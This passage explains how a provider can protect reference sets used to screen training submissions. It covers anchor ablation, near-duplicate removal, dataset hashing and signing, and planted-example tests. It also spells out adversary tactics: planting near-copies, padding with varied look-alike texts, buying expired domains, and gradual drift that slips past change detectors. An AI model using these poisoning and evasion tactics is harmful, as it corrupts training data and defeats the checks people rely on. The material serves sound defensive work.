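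The check can fail when an attack uses more copies. If the example needs 0.30 to pass, the adversary must plant at least 12 near-copies, which raise its average to 0.316. Removing one leaves the average at 0.302 and the decision unchanged, because the other 11 make up a larger share of the remaining 49 anchors. In the closer case, a single spare copy would defeat the check. Removing all the anchors from one supplier or on one topic would be a better test for such attacks. Clean sets can also produce false alarms, because an example close to the cutoff may depend on a single genuine anchor.

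Removing near-duplicates is simpler, and it stops both of these attacks. With only one of the 12 copies left, the average falls to 0.123. The adversary could respond with varied texts that resemble the target but not each other. If each had a similarity of 0.5 to the target, the adversary would need 25 texts instead of 12 in this case, and three instead of two in the closer one.

### Fixed versions and recorded sources

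These checks apply to a particular version of a reference set, so the provider needs to know that it is still using the version it checked. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, gives advice on this for AI training data in general.

For each dataset, the agencies recommend storing a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Whoever revises the data should digitally sign the new version, and the developer should record every change in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. If the signature check fails before a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole database. For a reference set, a useful record would list each anchor's source, who approved it and when it was added.

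Hashes catch changes made after the provider calculated them. They would expose an employee who swapped an anchor, or an outsider who changed a web page that a dataset links to. The second attack is cheap. The agencies cite research from 2023 in which buying enough expired web addresses to poison a large image dataset cost between $60 and $1,000. But if a set was already poisoned when the provider hashed it, the hash won't reveal the poisoning.

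For data crawled from the web, which has no original version to hash, the agencies suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites. They acknowledge that reviewers have trouble catching subtle edits that look valid to a person but affect a model.

The advice to treat slow changes in data as probably natural and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack could mislead a provider. Under this rule, an adversary who shifts a reference set a little with each update would look like natural drift. Comparing each new version with the first audited one, not just the previous one, would reveal the accumulated change. Source records would also show whether one supplier contributed most of the recent additions.

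### Matching the checks to the attack

The provider can stop harmful examples from getting through mainly by protecting the safe set. The most useful measures are reading every anchor, removing near-duplicates and voting across suppliers, all of which take little effort for 50 anchors. The provider can avoid rejecting useful examples mainly by protecting the harmful set, which is large enough for random audits and corrected averages to work well. Errors in that set are easier to recognise because an ordinary task example looks out of place among harmful ones.

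A provider can test the finished screen for both problems at once. It could add 100 verified harmful examples and 100 verified useful ones to a submission and count how many of each the screen keeps. If the screen discards all 100 harmful examples, then by the same $3/n$ rule it probably lets through less than 3% of harmful examples of that kind. This test would probably have revealed the general safe set's failure, which didn't show up in the model's helpfulness.

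The test can easily miss an attack on a narrow topic that none of the 200 examples cover, so the provider should include examples of the topics it worries about most. The test examples must not also be anchors, because an anchor matches itself perfectly, which would make the screen look more accurate than it is.
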